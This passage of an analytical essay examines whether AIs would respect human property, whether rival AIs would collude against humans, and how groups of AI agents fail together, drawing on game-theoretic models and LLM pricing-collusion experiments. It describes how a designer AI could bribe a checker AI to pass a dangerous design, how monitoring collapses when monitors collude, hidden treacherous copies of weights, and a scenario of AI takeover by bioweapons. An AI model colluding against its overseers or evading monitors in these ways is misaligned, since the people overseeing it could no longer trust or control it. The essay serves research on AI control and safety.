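Hanson needs a reason for AIs to apply the same law to humans as to themselves. The usual reason is that taking one group's property makes everyone else's less secure. *The case for AI property rights* adapts Martin Niemöller's lines to read "first they came for the humans". Niemöller, a German pastor, supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime only when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. An AI that let others rob humans might likewise become the next target.

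In a simple example, humans become safer from having their property seized as their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Suppose humans own 10 units of wealth and ten AI firms own 9 each. If the firms take everything humans have and share it equally, each gains 1 unit, but the seizure also creates a chance, *r*, that each firm will later lose its own 9 units in the same way. A firm gains from the seizure only if 9*r* is less than 1, so a risk above about 11 percent is enough to deter it. If the firms grow until each owns 99 units while humans still own 10, each firm still gains only 1 unit by robbing humans but has far more to lose, so a risk of just over 1 percent is enough.

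Critics of the doom argument have since applied similar reasoning to a single rogue firm. If a cat food company stopped production and tried to conquer the world so that it could make as much cat food as it liked, competitors would take its customers while it was buying weapons, and then the army would stop it. In an economy full of AIs, a rogue AI firm would face every other AI firm and governments with their own AIs, nearly all of which would want existing property rights to survive.

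This is a good argument against a firm that threatens everybody, but it is much weaker if the AIs agree to rob only humans, because *r* may then be close to zero. AIs could tell humans from machines as easily as the farmers in Yudkowsky and Soares's example tell hens from other farmers.

AIs would find it harder to take property from humans alone if human and AI finances were closely tied together. If AIs had lent money to humans and owned shares in the same companies, seizing human property would hurt AI creditors and shareholders too. Some people who make this argument therefore want AI to spread through the ordinary economy early. They think slowing or centralising it would make it easier to exclude humans later. But AIs that planned a seizure could sell their shares and call in their loans first.

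### Giving AIs rights of their own

Under present law, AIs are themselves property, so they have little reason to defend property rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can.

One model starts with a capable AI whose goals differ from its owner's. The owner may delete or retrain the AI at will, and the police would take the owner's side if it resisted. Threatening to punish the AI adds no deterrence, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained. Humans and AIs can each either ignore the other side or attack it, where attacking means trying to disable it permanently.

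| Without rights | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs only a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make AIs work for human goals, but would have to treat them less harshly. Suppose an obedient AI then gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to a war worth 1,000, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, with only 3,999 to share. Even when a division exists, humans must give up whatever the AI gains, so the AI has reason to doubt that they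 will keep doing so.

A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would fail too. If AIs broke it and won, there might be no courts left to sue them in. Salib and Goldstein rely on small contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could award damages if either side cheated. In their model, each deal brings both sides a payoff of 3. An attack is worth far more than a single deal, but it can happen only once, while the deals can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each side's total payoff is more than 5,000.

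| With rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

These rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, though war is still one of its equilibria. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, an AI does better by keeping the peace only if it is more than 50 percent sure that humans will too. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant these rights before AIs become dangerous. Humans would give something up by doing so, which makes it better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

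The model depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They say that if the two sides valued later deals less than earlier ones, it would generally take more deals before peace became the better choice. But if each deal is worth 1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of them is worth only 300 today. For trade to be worth more than an attack that yields 5,000, the value must fall by less than 0.06 percent from one deal to the next. So small a drop is plausible if the two sides make thousands of deals a day, but whether peace is the better choice still depends on how much they gain from trade each year compared with what they could seize.

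The model also fixes the winner's gain from a war at 5,000, while the traders keep getting richer. But an AI that won could go on producing with the world's mines, factories and power stations. If it could gain 4 from them in the time that one deal would have brought it 3, it would gain more by attacking peaceful humans, however long the trade might have lasted.

Salib and Goldstein say the trade must have no fixed end. If both sides knew that humans would have nothing left to sell after a certain date, the AI could gain by attacking just before then, and humans would want to attack even earlier.

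They also accept that rights would not restrain every AI. Their proposal is for AIs that might lose a war with humans or that still gain from trading with them. An AI that needed nothing from humans and risked nothing by attacking them would have no reason to respect their rights. If the first AI that humans considered for rights were that strong, they write, "we are dead either way." The doom argument is mostly about AIs this strong. But AIs may first spend years in the range the proposal covers, and a war then could also be catastrophic.

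Rights could also help an AI leave that middle range, since it could spend its earnings on weapons, computing power or research into improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would punish attempts to gain power much more heavily than the immediate harm would justify. They point out that fines can deter an AI only if it has property to lose.

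### When the strong respect the rights of the weak

People often have secure property without political power. American courts enforce the contracts of non-citizens, who can't vote in federal elections, and of foreign companies. Governments could tax these groups until their rights were worthless, but Salib and Goldstein note that few do, because a government that did would lose the benefits of dealing with them. They also cite evidence that trade can reduce violence. Religious conflict is lower today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

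These examples are encouraging, but the weaker parties in them have ways to deter mistreatment. A foreign company can take its investment elsewhere, and its government may defend it. A non-citizen usually has an employer, and perhaps relatives who can vote. Humans living on their savings among much stronger AIs might have nothing comparable.

The Portuguese Inquisition shows how property rights can fail. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, it persecuted New Christians, many of them merchants, who came from Jewish families that had converted to Catholicism. It took its victims' assets and used the money to find more victims. Once it had imprisoned a merchant, creditors could not recover their loans, according to the historian Pieter Emmer, whom Salib and Goldstein quote. Merchants from other countries became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

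So robbing one group did make other people's property less secure, as Hanson's argument predicts, but that did not save the merchants. Their creditors and trading partners lost money while the Inquisition gained it, and even the king and the nobility could do little to stop the seizures. A shared interest in secure property protects a weak group only if the people who lose from a seizure can overpower the people who gain.

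Hanson's comparison with retirement has a similar weakness. Societies let pensioners keep their savings, even though pensioners no longer work and couldn't defend themselves against the young. But many young people love someone who is old, and young people expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human.

AIs might be able to take human property legally by changing the law first. Hanson concedes that a democracy might worry about newcomers who could vote to overturn its laws, but AIs may not need votes. Between about 1760 and 1830, Parliament passed thousands of acts to enclose common land in England, and many villagers lost the right to graze animals or gather fuel there. Landowners dominated Parliament, and few villagers could vote. The economy kept growing, and the landowners' own property was no less secure afterwards. Rich AIs could pay for lobbyists and election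 campaigns to get similar laws passed. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs from buying political influence, but AIs could try to change that law too.

Humans might also be the first to break the bargain. Suppose AIs became so rich that humans could gain 50,000 by seizing everything they owned. If each deal were still worth 3, humans would have to expect at least 16,667 further deals for peace to be worth more. Governments do sometimes seize property, as Mexico did in 1938 when it took over the foreign companies that ran its oil industry. An AI that expected the same treatment would have good reason to hide its wealth or arm itself.

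Salib and Goldstein think humans would probably unite to revoke AIs' rights if some AIs tried and failed to seize power. That should ease the worry that granting rights would be irreversible. But it also gives a peaceful AI less reason to rely on its rights, since it could lose them because of what another AI did.

### Who would enforce the law

Someone would have to enforce these rights against the strongest AIs. Hanson is reassured by the way people control large organisations, which are already "super-intelligences" compared with any one person. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he says competition between organisations keeps them tolerable. But today's organisations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak secrets or go on strike. A firm made up entirely of AIs might lack these checks.

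Mohseni argues that binding institutions shift the need for alignment to whoever enforces the rules. If AIs remain tools, everyone else depends on how much the people who control the AIs care about others. If AIs have goals of their own and humans can no longer restrain them, the enforcer has to be either another AI, whose goals humans then depend on, or a constraint inside each AI, which is itself a form of alignment.

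In a related objection, a reader of Hanson's 2009 post asked why engineers who can build AIs that value obeying the law wouldn't give them other good values as well. Obedience might still be easier to instill, because laws are written down and an AI can follow them without caring about anyone. But a superintelligence could obey every law and still ruin people with contracts they don't understand.

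Mohseni also calculates how large a penalty an enforcer must be able to impose on an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them. A deal can leave humans better off than before AI only if the fraction of its potential output that the AI would lose by breaking the deal is larger than the fraction of resources that humans need. Suppose humans need 20 percent of resources, and the AI could produce 100 units but would lose 30 by breaking the deal. It would lose 30 percent, so the law can protect humans. If the AI's potential output grows to 1,000 units and the penalty is still 30, it would lose only 3 percent, and the same law no longer protects humans.

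AI police might keep up with stronger AIs, but some of the police could be misaligned too. In another of Mohseni's models, aligned AIs give humans part of their resources, while misaligned AIs keep everything and so grow faster unless someone punishes them. Suppose aligned AIs give up 20 percent, and honest monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 80 percent of what each one caught has. A misaligned AI then loses 40 percent on average, more than an aligned AI gives up, so misaligned AIs die out.

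But monitoring weakens if the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch and misaligned monitors never report anyone. When half of all AIs are misaligned, these monitors catch only a quarter of offenders, and the expected loss falls to 20 percent. If the misaligned share rises any further, misaligned AIs take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside that population. They could be humans, who may not understand what the AIs are doing, or AIs different enough that they would not go wrong in the same way.

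## Whether rival AIs would restrain one another or side together against humans

AIs that monitor other AIs can protect humans only if they don't side with the AIs they monitor. Many people hope that AIs with different goals would keep one another in check. Even if every developer fails to give its AI the right goals, they will probably fail in different ways. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to be loyal to one whose goal is to make staples, so humans could reward each for reporting the other.

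In points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky rejects the hope that rival AIs would restrain one another. He predicts in point 34 that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because he thinks they could reason about one another's code and humans couldn't do so reliably. In point 35, he argues that setting AIs against each other probably wouldn't prevent this, since "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent" (quoted from the version MIRI hosts).

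In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and another checks the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, so it doesn't need to know what this checker wants. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains far more by approving a dangerous design than from any reward humans would give it for raising the alarm. In a simpler version, the designer hides in its design the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. A superhuman checker would spot code that a human would miss.

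The example works only if the checker can verify what the designer will do later. Logicians and computer scientists have shown how two programs could do this in a very simple case.

### How two programs can trust each other

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two selfish players who meet once will therefore both defect. But suppose each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

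The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, they get 3 each, and a player who switched to any other program would get at most 1. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, which doesn't change how the program works, the two programs defect against each other.

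*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the paper Yudkowsky co-wrote on programs that read each other's code, presents a more flexible solution. Its program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other if they have enough time to search for proofs. It may seem that they could just as well both defect, since each needs a proof about the other, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows otherwise. It says that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, a proof of P would satisfy each program's condition for cooperating, so P would be true. Anyone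 can establish this by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, which both programs will find with enough time.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the mathematics it relies on is sound. But it also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

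| What each program earns | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against an exact copy | Against itself rewritten in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only program | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's harshness with a joke about the common cold. A cold virus could mutate and put you in hospital but doesn't, so you could say it is cooperating with you. Nobody thinks you should infect your friends in return. You gain nothing by being kind to the virus, because it would behave the same way whatever you did. They add that you might well negotiate with a virus that could predict your actions and adjust its mutations accordingly.

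Humans dealing with superintelligences might be in the virus's position. Even if we were willing to cooperate with AIs that treated us well, we couldn't read their code to find out which ones would. An AI that reasoned like PrudentBot could exclude us without being hostile. We can still reward or punish an AI for what it has done, but only until it can take over.

### What the proof leaves out

Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether these results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once. They describe the perfectly reliable exchange of code as artificial, and say the programs might need impossibly long computations. They say they have shown that such cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical.

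Modern AIs would find it especially hard to prove things about each other, because nobody can yet read their weights. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require proof. He writes of AIs reasoning about probability distributions over each other's code, which amounts to making good guesses. Suppose two AIs get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each cooperates if it predicts that the other will, and its predictions are right with probability *a*. An AI that cooperates then gets 3*a* on average, while one that defects gets *a* + 5(1 − *a*). Cooperating is better if *a* is more than 5/7, or about 71 percent. If the rewards for betrayal were larger, the AIs would have to predict each other more accurately, but they would never need certainty.

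The AIs would also need to know that the code they had read was the code their partner was running. An AI could show its partner a trustworthy set of weights and run a different one, or keep a treacherous copy of itself in another data centre. Inspecting each other's hardware would solve this, but while humans own the data centres, two AIs can't easily do that unnoticed.

Even AIs that trusted each other completely would have to agree on terms. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious deal, but most real conflicts have many possible ones. If one AI insists on 60 percent of the gains and another on 50 percent, they can learn from reading each other's code only that they will fail to agree. Barasz and colleagues left this problem unsolved.

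They expected it to be harder still with three agents, who might have to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split. Suppose A and B plan to take 50 each out of 100. C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50, which leaves B with nothing, and so on. Any division can be overturned, because two of the agents can always exclude the third and divide its share. In principle, humans could use this instability to join a coalition by offering an agent a larger share. But the haggling stops as soon as two agents can bind themselves to a deal. That favours whoever can make binding commitments fastest, which would probably be the AIs.

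### Merging goals in proportion to power

AIs might also settle their differences by building a successor together and handing everything over to it. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs jointly design such a successor, called Consensus-1.

Suppose AI A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war against AI B, and the war would destroy 20 of the 100 units of resources they are fighting over. If they fight, A can expect 48 units and B 32. If they instead build a successor AI that spends 60 units on A's goal and 40 on B's, both do better. They also don't have to trust each other's promises, because each can inspect the successor before giving up its own power.

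Having the successor maximise a weighted sum of the two goals can leave one AI with nothing. Suppose A's goal has a weight of 0.6 and B's has 0.4, A wants as many paperclips as possible, B wants as many staples as possible, and each takes the same amount of metal to make. The successor will make only paperclips, because every unit of metal scores 0.6 as paperclips and 0.4 as staples. B would never agree to that. A weighted sum does produce a 60–40 split if each AI values every doubling of its resources equally, so that extra resources matter less and less to it. Otherwise the AIs would have to write the split into the successor's design or draw lots for all the resources. Superintelligences could presumably do either.

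Humans could not safely join such a merger. If they knew how to check that the successor really cared about them, they could build an aligned AI themselves and wouldn't need to play misaligned ones off against each other.

Barnett points out that current AIs can't merge in this way. Engineers can combine the weights of two models, but he doubts this reliably produces an agent that pursues both sets of goals. He expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, so power would also become concentrated gradually and people would have time to notice and pull back. He thinks humans would already have handed over control by the time AIs could coordinate almost perfectly, leaving the problem to our smarter descendants. He also thinks decision theory has little to do with why coordination is difficult. Large organisations struggle mostly because keeping everyone informed and working on the same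 thing takes so much effort.

Barnett is right that reading each other's code wouldn't help two AIs run a factory. But a plot against humans might need much less coordination than that. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI checking a design only has to approve it and keep quiet. Gradual progress also helps only if people can see it. People would probably catch AIs that were bad at plotting together, but might learn nothing about the ones that were good at it.

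### Siding together without any exotic theory

Strong parties have often agreed to exploit weaker ones without being able to read each other's minds. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that deeply distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and invited no Africans. They had diplomats, a shared legal tradition and long experience of bargaining with each other. AIs could have a similar advantage over humans because they could exchange thousands of offers before a human committee could hold its first meeting. Any offer that humans made to one AI would be out of date once its rivals had made their counter-offers.

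This seems to me the better argument for expecting AIs to side together, since it relies on something that happens all the time, though it allows for exceptions. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, gained a great deal by playing Britain and France off against each other for about half a century. They lost most of that leverage after 1763, when France gave up nearly all its territory in North America. Their example suggests that a weaker party can benefit from a rivalry between stronger ones but can't keep it going.

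### Diverse AIs with narrow tasks

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent collusion by choosing carefully how AIs work together. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) set out conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and Drexler has since restated them in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
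|---|---|
| There are few AIs | There are many |
| A plot can succeed even if some AIs refuse to join | One informer can ruin it |
| The AIs have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any AI can communicate with any other | Information flows only through a few narrow channels |
| The AIs deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes one-off decisions that the others can't easily observe |
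| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation |

Developers control most of these conditions. Drexler imagines an organisation in which no single AI has to be trustworthy. Several AIs compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. Humans choose a plan, specialised AIs carry out the steps, and other AIs monitor the work. Each AI sees only the information it needs. Its weights stay fixed and it remembers nothing from earlier tasks, so it can't build trust with a partner over time.

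A small calculation shows why he puts so much weight on diversity. Suppose each AI has a 95 percent chance of going along with a plot, and one refusal exposes it. If twenty AIs decide independently, the chance that they all go along is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. With a hundred AIs, it is less than 1 percent. But if all hundred are copies of one model and always decide the same way, the chance is still 95 percent, so adding AIs helps only to the extent that they differ.

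Yudkowsky would object that clever AIs don't choose at random, and that if all of them gain by staying quiet, they will see this and stay quiet. In an exchange with Drexler, he conceded that some sets of superintelligences would betray one another, and that people could probably keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating. He then asked what those weak AIs could do to stop someone else's stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that they could help design and build defences in advance and test them against simulated attacks, so that the world would already be hard to attack when stronger AIs arrived.

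Drexler set out to show only that collusion isn't inevitable, and he has done so. But developers may not build AIs the way he proposes. It is cheaper to have a copy of the same model review a program than to use a different model, and agents are more useful when they can communicate freely and remember what they have done. Companies that make these choices fall in the left-hand column of the table. His scheme also needs people who can tell a good warning from a bad one, because they will have to decide which AI to believe if one superhuman AI calls a design safe and another calls it a trap.

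### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

A dispute over *AI 2027* shows how much depends on having at least one strong AI outside the coalition. In the scenario's worse ending, Consensus-1 fills the prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it quietly spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the few survivors.

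In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted the rest of the scenario for the sake of argument but attacked this ending. He complained that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors.

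Buterin estimated that better air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would stop even measles. But he put the likely range at 10 to 20, and a tenfold cut would not be enough for that. He didn't expect humans to come through a biological attack unharmed, but he hoped that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a comfortable position in the world.

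He made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use AI tools to find the bugs in their code before attackers did. People facing a superhuman persuader could have a slightly weaker AI of their own help them judge the persuader's claims. All this requires that Consensus-1 doesn't already control the police, the computer networks and the news.

Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, reposted the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he had described, but he expected the leading companies to have merged with their rivals or crushed them by 2028. The coalition would then control the only AIs able to build good defences, so it could neglect the defences that mattered and make a show of funding the rest. Filters and secure networks also wouldn't be enough to win a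 war, he argued, because a country like France would still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk, thought people might catch such sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defence projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, the company would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubted that the suspicion would lead to anything. He said outsiders can already list reforms that AI companies ought to make and don't, yet no consensus forms that the companies are evil. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied that a company's whole staff would have much more influence over its AI than a few campaigners have over a company. Kokotajlo conceded the point for a company whose staff distrusted its AI.

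The two sides also disagreed about how close a rival has to be. Kokotajlo thought an aligned AI six months behind would lose, and said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Davidson answered that six months matters little if it takes years to build the factories and weapons for a takeover. The leading companies are now about as close as Kokotajlo wanted, but he meant during a period of explosive progress, when the same delay would mean a much larger gap in capabilities. He also thought at least one of the close rivals would have to be aligned, and that aligning it would probably set its developer back more than three months.

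Buterin's defences therefore need a strong AI that is willing to build them. He argues well against the idea that one coalition would easily defeat a capable, independent rival, but has much less to say about a world where every strong AI is misaligned. Another commenter, Abram Demski, doubted that even thousands of AI companies would produce truly independent AIs, because they would all train their systems in similar ways on similar data.

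### Whether humans could buy an informer

Davidson then asked why a misaligned AI would side with other AIs when it could expose them and ask humans for a reward. Suppose three AIs plan to take over and split everything equally. If humans offer 80 percent to the first one that reports the plot, reporting is worth more than a one-third share as long as the AI is at least 42 percent sure that humans will keep their promise. A smaller offer is enough when there are more conspirators, because each expects a smaller share. With twenty AIs, each share is only 5 percent, so an offer of 12 percent would tempt an AI that was equally sure.

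An AI with modest goals would inform for an even smaller reward. If a 1 percent share would fully satisfy it, it gains by informing whenever it thinks humans are more likely to deliver that share than the plot is to succeed. Governments already use this method against cartels by sparing the first member that confesses. It works because companies believe the government will keep its word.

The AIs' beliefs about humans are the weak point in such deals. Finnveden thought it less than 50 percent likely that humans would make a large enough offer, even if that offer would prevent a takeover. Thane Ruthenis went further, saying humans could never make a real deal with a superintelligence because they couldn't enforce it or verify that the AI was keeping its side. Ruthenis argued that any tool the AI gave them for checking would be a trick.

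Ruthenis's objection is strong if the AI has to do something for humans in the future, such as govern them well, but weaker if it only has to hand over evidence now. People might be able to confirm that a hidden message or a stolen copy of an AI's weights was real without understanding the AI that revealed it. In that case the AI takes the risk, since it has to trust humans to reward it afterwards.

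Davidson argued that humans can make more credible promises to AIs than AI conspirators can make to one another, because humans can use courts and laws they intend to preserve, while the conspirators must trust liars and lawbreakers. Revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win for much the same reason. Finnveden replied that the AIs needn't rely on promises if they could ensure that each kept some power after the takeover. A few well-meaning people, by contrast, can't give an AI legal rights that later governments are unlikely to revoke. He conceded that an AI with modest goals might settle for a large bitcoin wallet.

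I think offering to reward an AI for informing on the others is the most promising way to break up a coalition of AIs, but nobody has yet made such an offer in a form that an AI would have good reason to believe. It would also work less well on AIs that think alike. If each expects the others to decide as it does, it won't expect to be the only one to inform and collect the reward. It will compare what happens if they all inform with what happens if none do, and it may prefer the second.

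### AIs that keep prices high

Researchers have seen AIs cooperate at someone else's expense mostly in markets. If two shops both keep their prices high, they earn more at their customers' expense. Each could gain for a while by undercutting the other, so they are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose each round has the payoffs used above, and if either seller cuts its price, both charge competitive prices for ever after. A seller that keeps its price high gets 3 in every round. One that cuts gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round. If a seller values the next round's profit at *d* times this round's, keeping the price high is better when

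3 / (1 − *d*) > 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*),

which means that *d* must be above one half. If sellers notice a rival's price cut only half the time, *d* must be above two-thirds. One impatient or badly informed seller can therefore spoil the arrangement for both.

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could discover this kind of collusion by trial and error, without communicating. Assad and colleagues later found that pricing software raised profit margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors had adopted it. In 2025 Fish and colleagues found that agents built on large language models also kept prices high without being told to collude, and that the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were.

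*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the sellers differ. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers. Each round, every agent set a price, then saw its own sales and profit, but it had no formula for how customers would respond. The researchers made agents patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

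| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a model less than half the size | 21% |
| One patient agent and one simple learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
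| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The patient pairs of agents often said they set their prices to avoid a price war. The results mostly support Drexler, since agents colluded less when their goals, information or design differed, and collusion among five agents did not last. Groups of three were an exception, reaching the highest prices of all, though more slowly.

When the models differed in size, the larger one led in setting a high price and the smaller one followed, so the gap in ability made their roles clearer. Many plans for controlling AI have a weaker but more trusted model check a stronger one. The experiment is evidence against assuming that a difference in ability will stop two AIs from cooperating. It doesn't show that the checker would go along with the stronger model, because both sellers had the same goal.

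In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested ways to stop the collusion. He repeated part of the experiment by Fish and colleagues with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and again found prices above the competitive level, though lower than in the original. Warning the agents against collusion lowered prices but didn't eliminate the problem. Charging them the damages they could expect to pay if a regulator caught them brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a seller that priced at random worked best, pushing prices below what theory predicted for a market with such a seller. Garra calls this evidence preliminary, but it fits the rest of the dispute, since changing the agents' incentives worked better than warning them.

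These experiments show that AIs can cooperate at a third party's expense without reading each other's code or even exchanging messages. They are much weaker evidence about whether superintelligences would unite against humanity. The agents could only set prices, and none could earn a reward by reporting the other. A formula simulated their customers, who therefore could not sue, organise or make a counter-offer. Differences between the agents sometimes broke up collusion, in some cases because one could not interpret the other's signals. More capable AIs might overcome those differences, but they might also find better ways to cheat each other.

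The sellers were also following their instructions to earn a profit, and high prices were a good way to do that. A takeover would require AIs to work together against their own users and owners, which no pricing experiment has tested. But customers can lose out even when every AI in the market does what its owner wants.

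## How systems that each do their job can still fail together

Some researchers who study groups of AIs think proponents of the doom argument give too little weight to harm from AIs that do what their owners want, as the pricing agents did. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, blame the way developers build AI. They borrow the term "solipsistic" from the philosophical idea that nothing exists outside one's own mind, and apply it to methods that treat people and other AIs as part of an environment that an AI can learn to predict but that never reacts to it.

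They agree that the usual worry about a misaligned AI, such as one that turns the world into paperclips, "has merit". But they think it overlooks a problem that is already widespread. An AI can do exactly what its makers want and still make things worse once others react to it. If so, aligning each AI separately would not be enough.

### Training for a world that doesn't react

Developers usually train an AI on a fixed collection of text, adjust it with a fixed model of what people approve of, and test it on a fixed set of questions. These don't change as the AI improves. Trivedi and colleagues say this builds in three assumptions: the world doesn't depend on how the AI behaves, the world will be the same after release as before, and other agents are just part of the world.

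The mathematical version is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent making a series of choices. It specifies the possible situations, the available actions, the rewards and the probability of each next situation. Because these probabilities are fixed, the agent has a best strategy, and training is a search for it.

After the AI is released, people, companies and other AIs see how it behaves and change what they do. The outcome then depends on everyone's strategy, so the decision process becomes a Markov game, which has several players. Each player's best strategy depends on what the others do, so there may be no single best strategy, and the players may settle into a bad equilibrium.

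Trivedi and colleagues define the train-test-deploy gap as an AI's score on data from before its release minus its score once others have responded to it. Suppose a trading AI exploits a pattern in other traders' behaviour, and *x* measures how aggressively it does so. On past data it scores 10 + 4*x*. In the real market, other traders adapt, which lowers its score by 2*x*².

| Aggressiveness (*x*) | Score on past data | Score after release | Gap |
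|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 22 | 4 | 18 |

Once *x* passes 1, every improvement on past data makes the AI perform worse in use. Trivedi and colleagues call this self-undermining, and they prove that it happens whenever other agents' reactions hurt the AI by more than it gains directly. This result is almost true by definition, and the proof doesn't show how often real reactions are that strong. Some reactions help the AI, as when people learn to write clearer requests to a chatbot.

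### Full restaurants with empty tables

Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI services book restaurant tables for their users, and each learns to make phantom bookings. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing programs count the fake bookings as real demand. Hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though restaurants that are officially full have empty tables.

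They give no payoffs, so the ones below are invented. Each service either books one table per party or books several and cancels the extras late. Each service's payoff measures how good an evening its users have.

| Other services that hoard | Payoff from booking honestly | Payoff from hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 12 |
| One | 7 | 8 |
| Both | 3 | 5 |

Hoarding is better in every row, so all three services hoard and get 5 each, when booking honestly would have got them 10 each. Each service has still done its job, because its users would have had an even worse evening if it alone had stopped hoarding. The train-test-deploy gap is also large, at 7. A developer who tested hoarding on last year's bookings, when no service did it, would have expected a payoff of 12, but the payoff after release is 5.

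A smarter service wouldn't solve this, because it would predict that the others would hoard and still hoard itself. Aligning it more closely with its users wouldn't help either, because hoarding serves them. A cancellation charge would work. If it reduced the payoff from hoarding by 3, the right-hand column would become 9, 5 and 2, and booking honestly would be better in every row. Trivedi and colleagues want researchers to design AIs and rules like this together, and to test AIs against people and programs that adapt to them.

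### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into three kinds, based on the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

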